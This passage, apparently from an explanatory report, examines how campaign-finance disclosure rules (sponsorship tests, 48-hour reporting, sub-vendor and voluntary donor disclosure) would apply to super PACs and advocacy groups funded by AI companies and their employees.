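California requires a sponsored committee to include its sponsor's name in its title, and most committees that advertise on ballot measures must list their top three contributors of $50,000 or more in their ads. One test of sponsorship is whether a committee gets at least 80 per cent of its money from an organisation, counting gifts from the organisation's officers and employees.

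Under that test, Think Big, which got 98 per cent of its money from Leading the Future, would have to call itself "sponsored by Leading the Future". Defending Our Values, at about 94 per cent, would have to name Public First Action. Jobs and Democracy, at 74 per cent, would not have to, unless another test applied, such as who sets its spending policy. Anthropic's employees supplied 64 per cent of the Public First super PAC's money, which is also below the threshold.

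The rule worked as written for OpenAI's child safety committee. OpenAI's filing, on a form for limited liability companies, also listed the company's owner and, behind that, Microsoft and an entity called OAI Corporation. A federal version would help identify the people behind a donor named only as a company. It would not have helped the charities that received the coalition's emails, because an invitation to join a coalition is not an advertisement.

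### Faster reports and hidden vendors

Faster reporting reduces privacy the least, because super PACs must name these donors anyway. Candidates already have to report gifts of $1,000 or more within 48 hours if they arrive less than 20 days before an election. The same rule for super PACs might not have covered the money in Colorado, because Latino Victory Fund's first advertisements appeared 21 days before the vote. A rule that applied all year to gifts above, say, $100,000 would have covered it.

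That rule would also have shown New Yorkers in May that Dario Amodei had funded Public First. It would have shown South Carolinians who was behind Building the Future, if the group's money arrived before the last days of the campaign. Campaign Legal Center wants Congress and the FEC to end the use of late-formed super PACs, and a 48-hour rule would remove most of their advantage. But it would not reveal who had given to a nonprofit that funds a super PAC, directly or through other groups.

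A sub-vendor disclosure rule would require a super PAC to report the firms and people its main contractor pays. California already requires this for payments of $500 or more, so it is practical. Such a rule would have shown whether Lantern and Summit Ridge were real media firms or merely passed the money on. Consultants might lose clients who dislike their other work, but that commercial concern is a much weaker objection than a donor's fear of reprisal. The rule would not have revealed the influencers Build American AI recruited unless it also covered nonprofits that do not report to the FEC.

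### Publishing donors voluntarily

None of these laws would force Build American AI to say who paid for advertising about China or a federal AI law. Congress could try to extend them. The DISCLOSE Act covers advertising about judicial nominees, who do not stand for election, so its sponsors believe that the public's interest in disclosure goes beyond voting. But *Buckley* and *Citizens United* dealt with elections, and a law that required groups to name everyone who pays for an argument about policy would look more like the demands the Court rejected in *NAACP* and *Bonta*.

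Voluntary publication is the most realistic remedy for this kind of advocacy, and groups could start at once. Its weakness is that the publisher decides what to include. Anthropic, for example, announced its first gift without mentioning the restriction. A useful list would give each donor's name, the date and amount of each gift, any restrictions on it, and the share of the group's income that the list covers.

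A group that has promised its donors privacy can ask them to waive it. If some refuse, the group can leave out their names but publish the size of each gift and whether the donor works for, invests in or is an AI company. Public First Action could protect a nervous OpenAI engineer this way and still let a legislator see whether an OpenAI competitor was paying for the group's election work. Build American AI could do the same for the "four separate entities" in Leamer's text message. If OpenAI is not one of them, a full list would support the company's denial.
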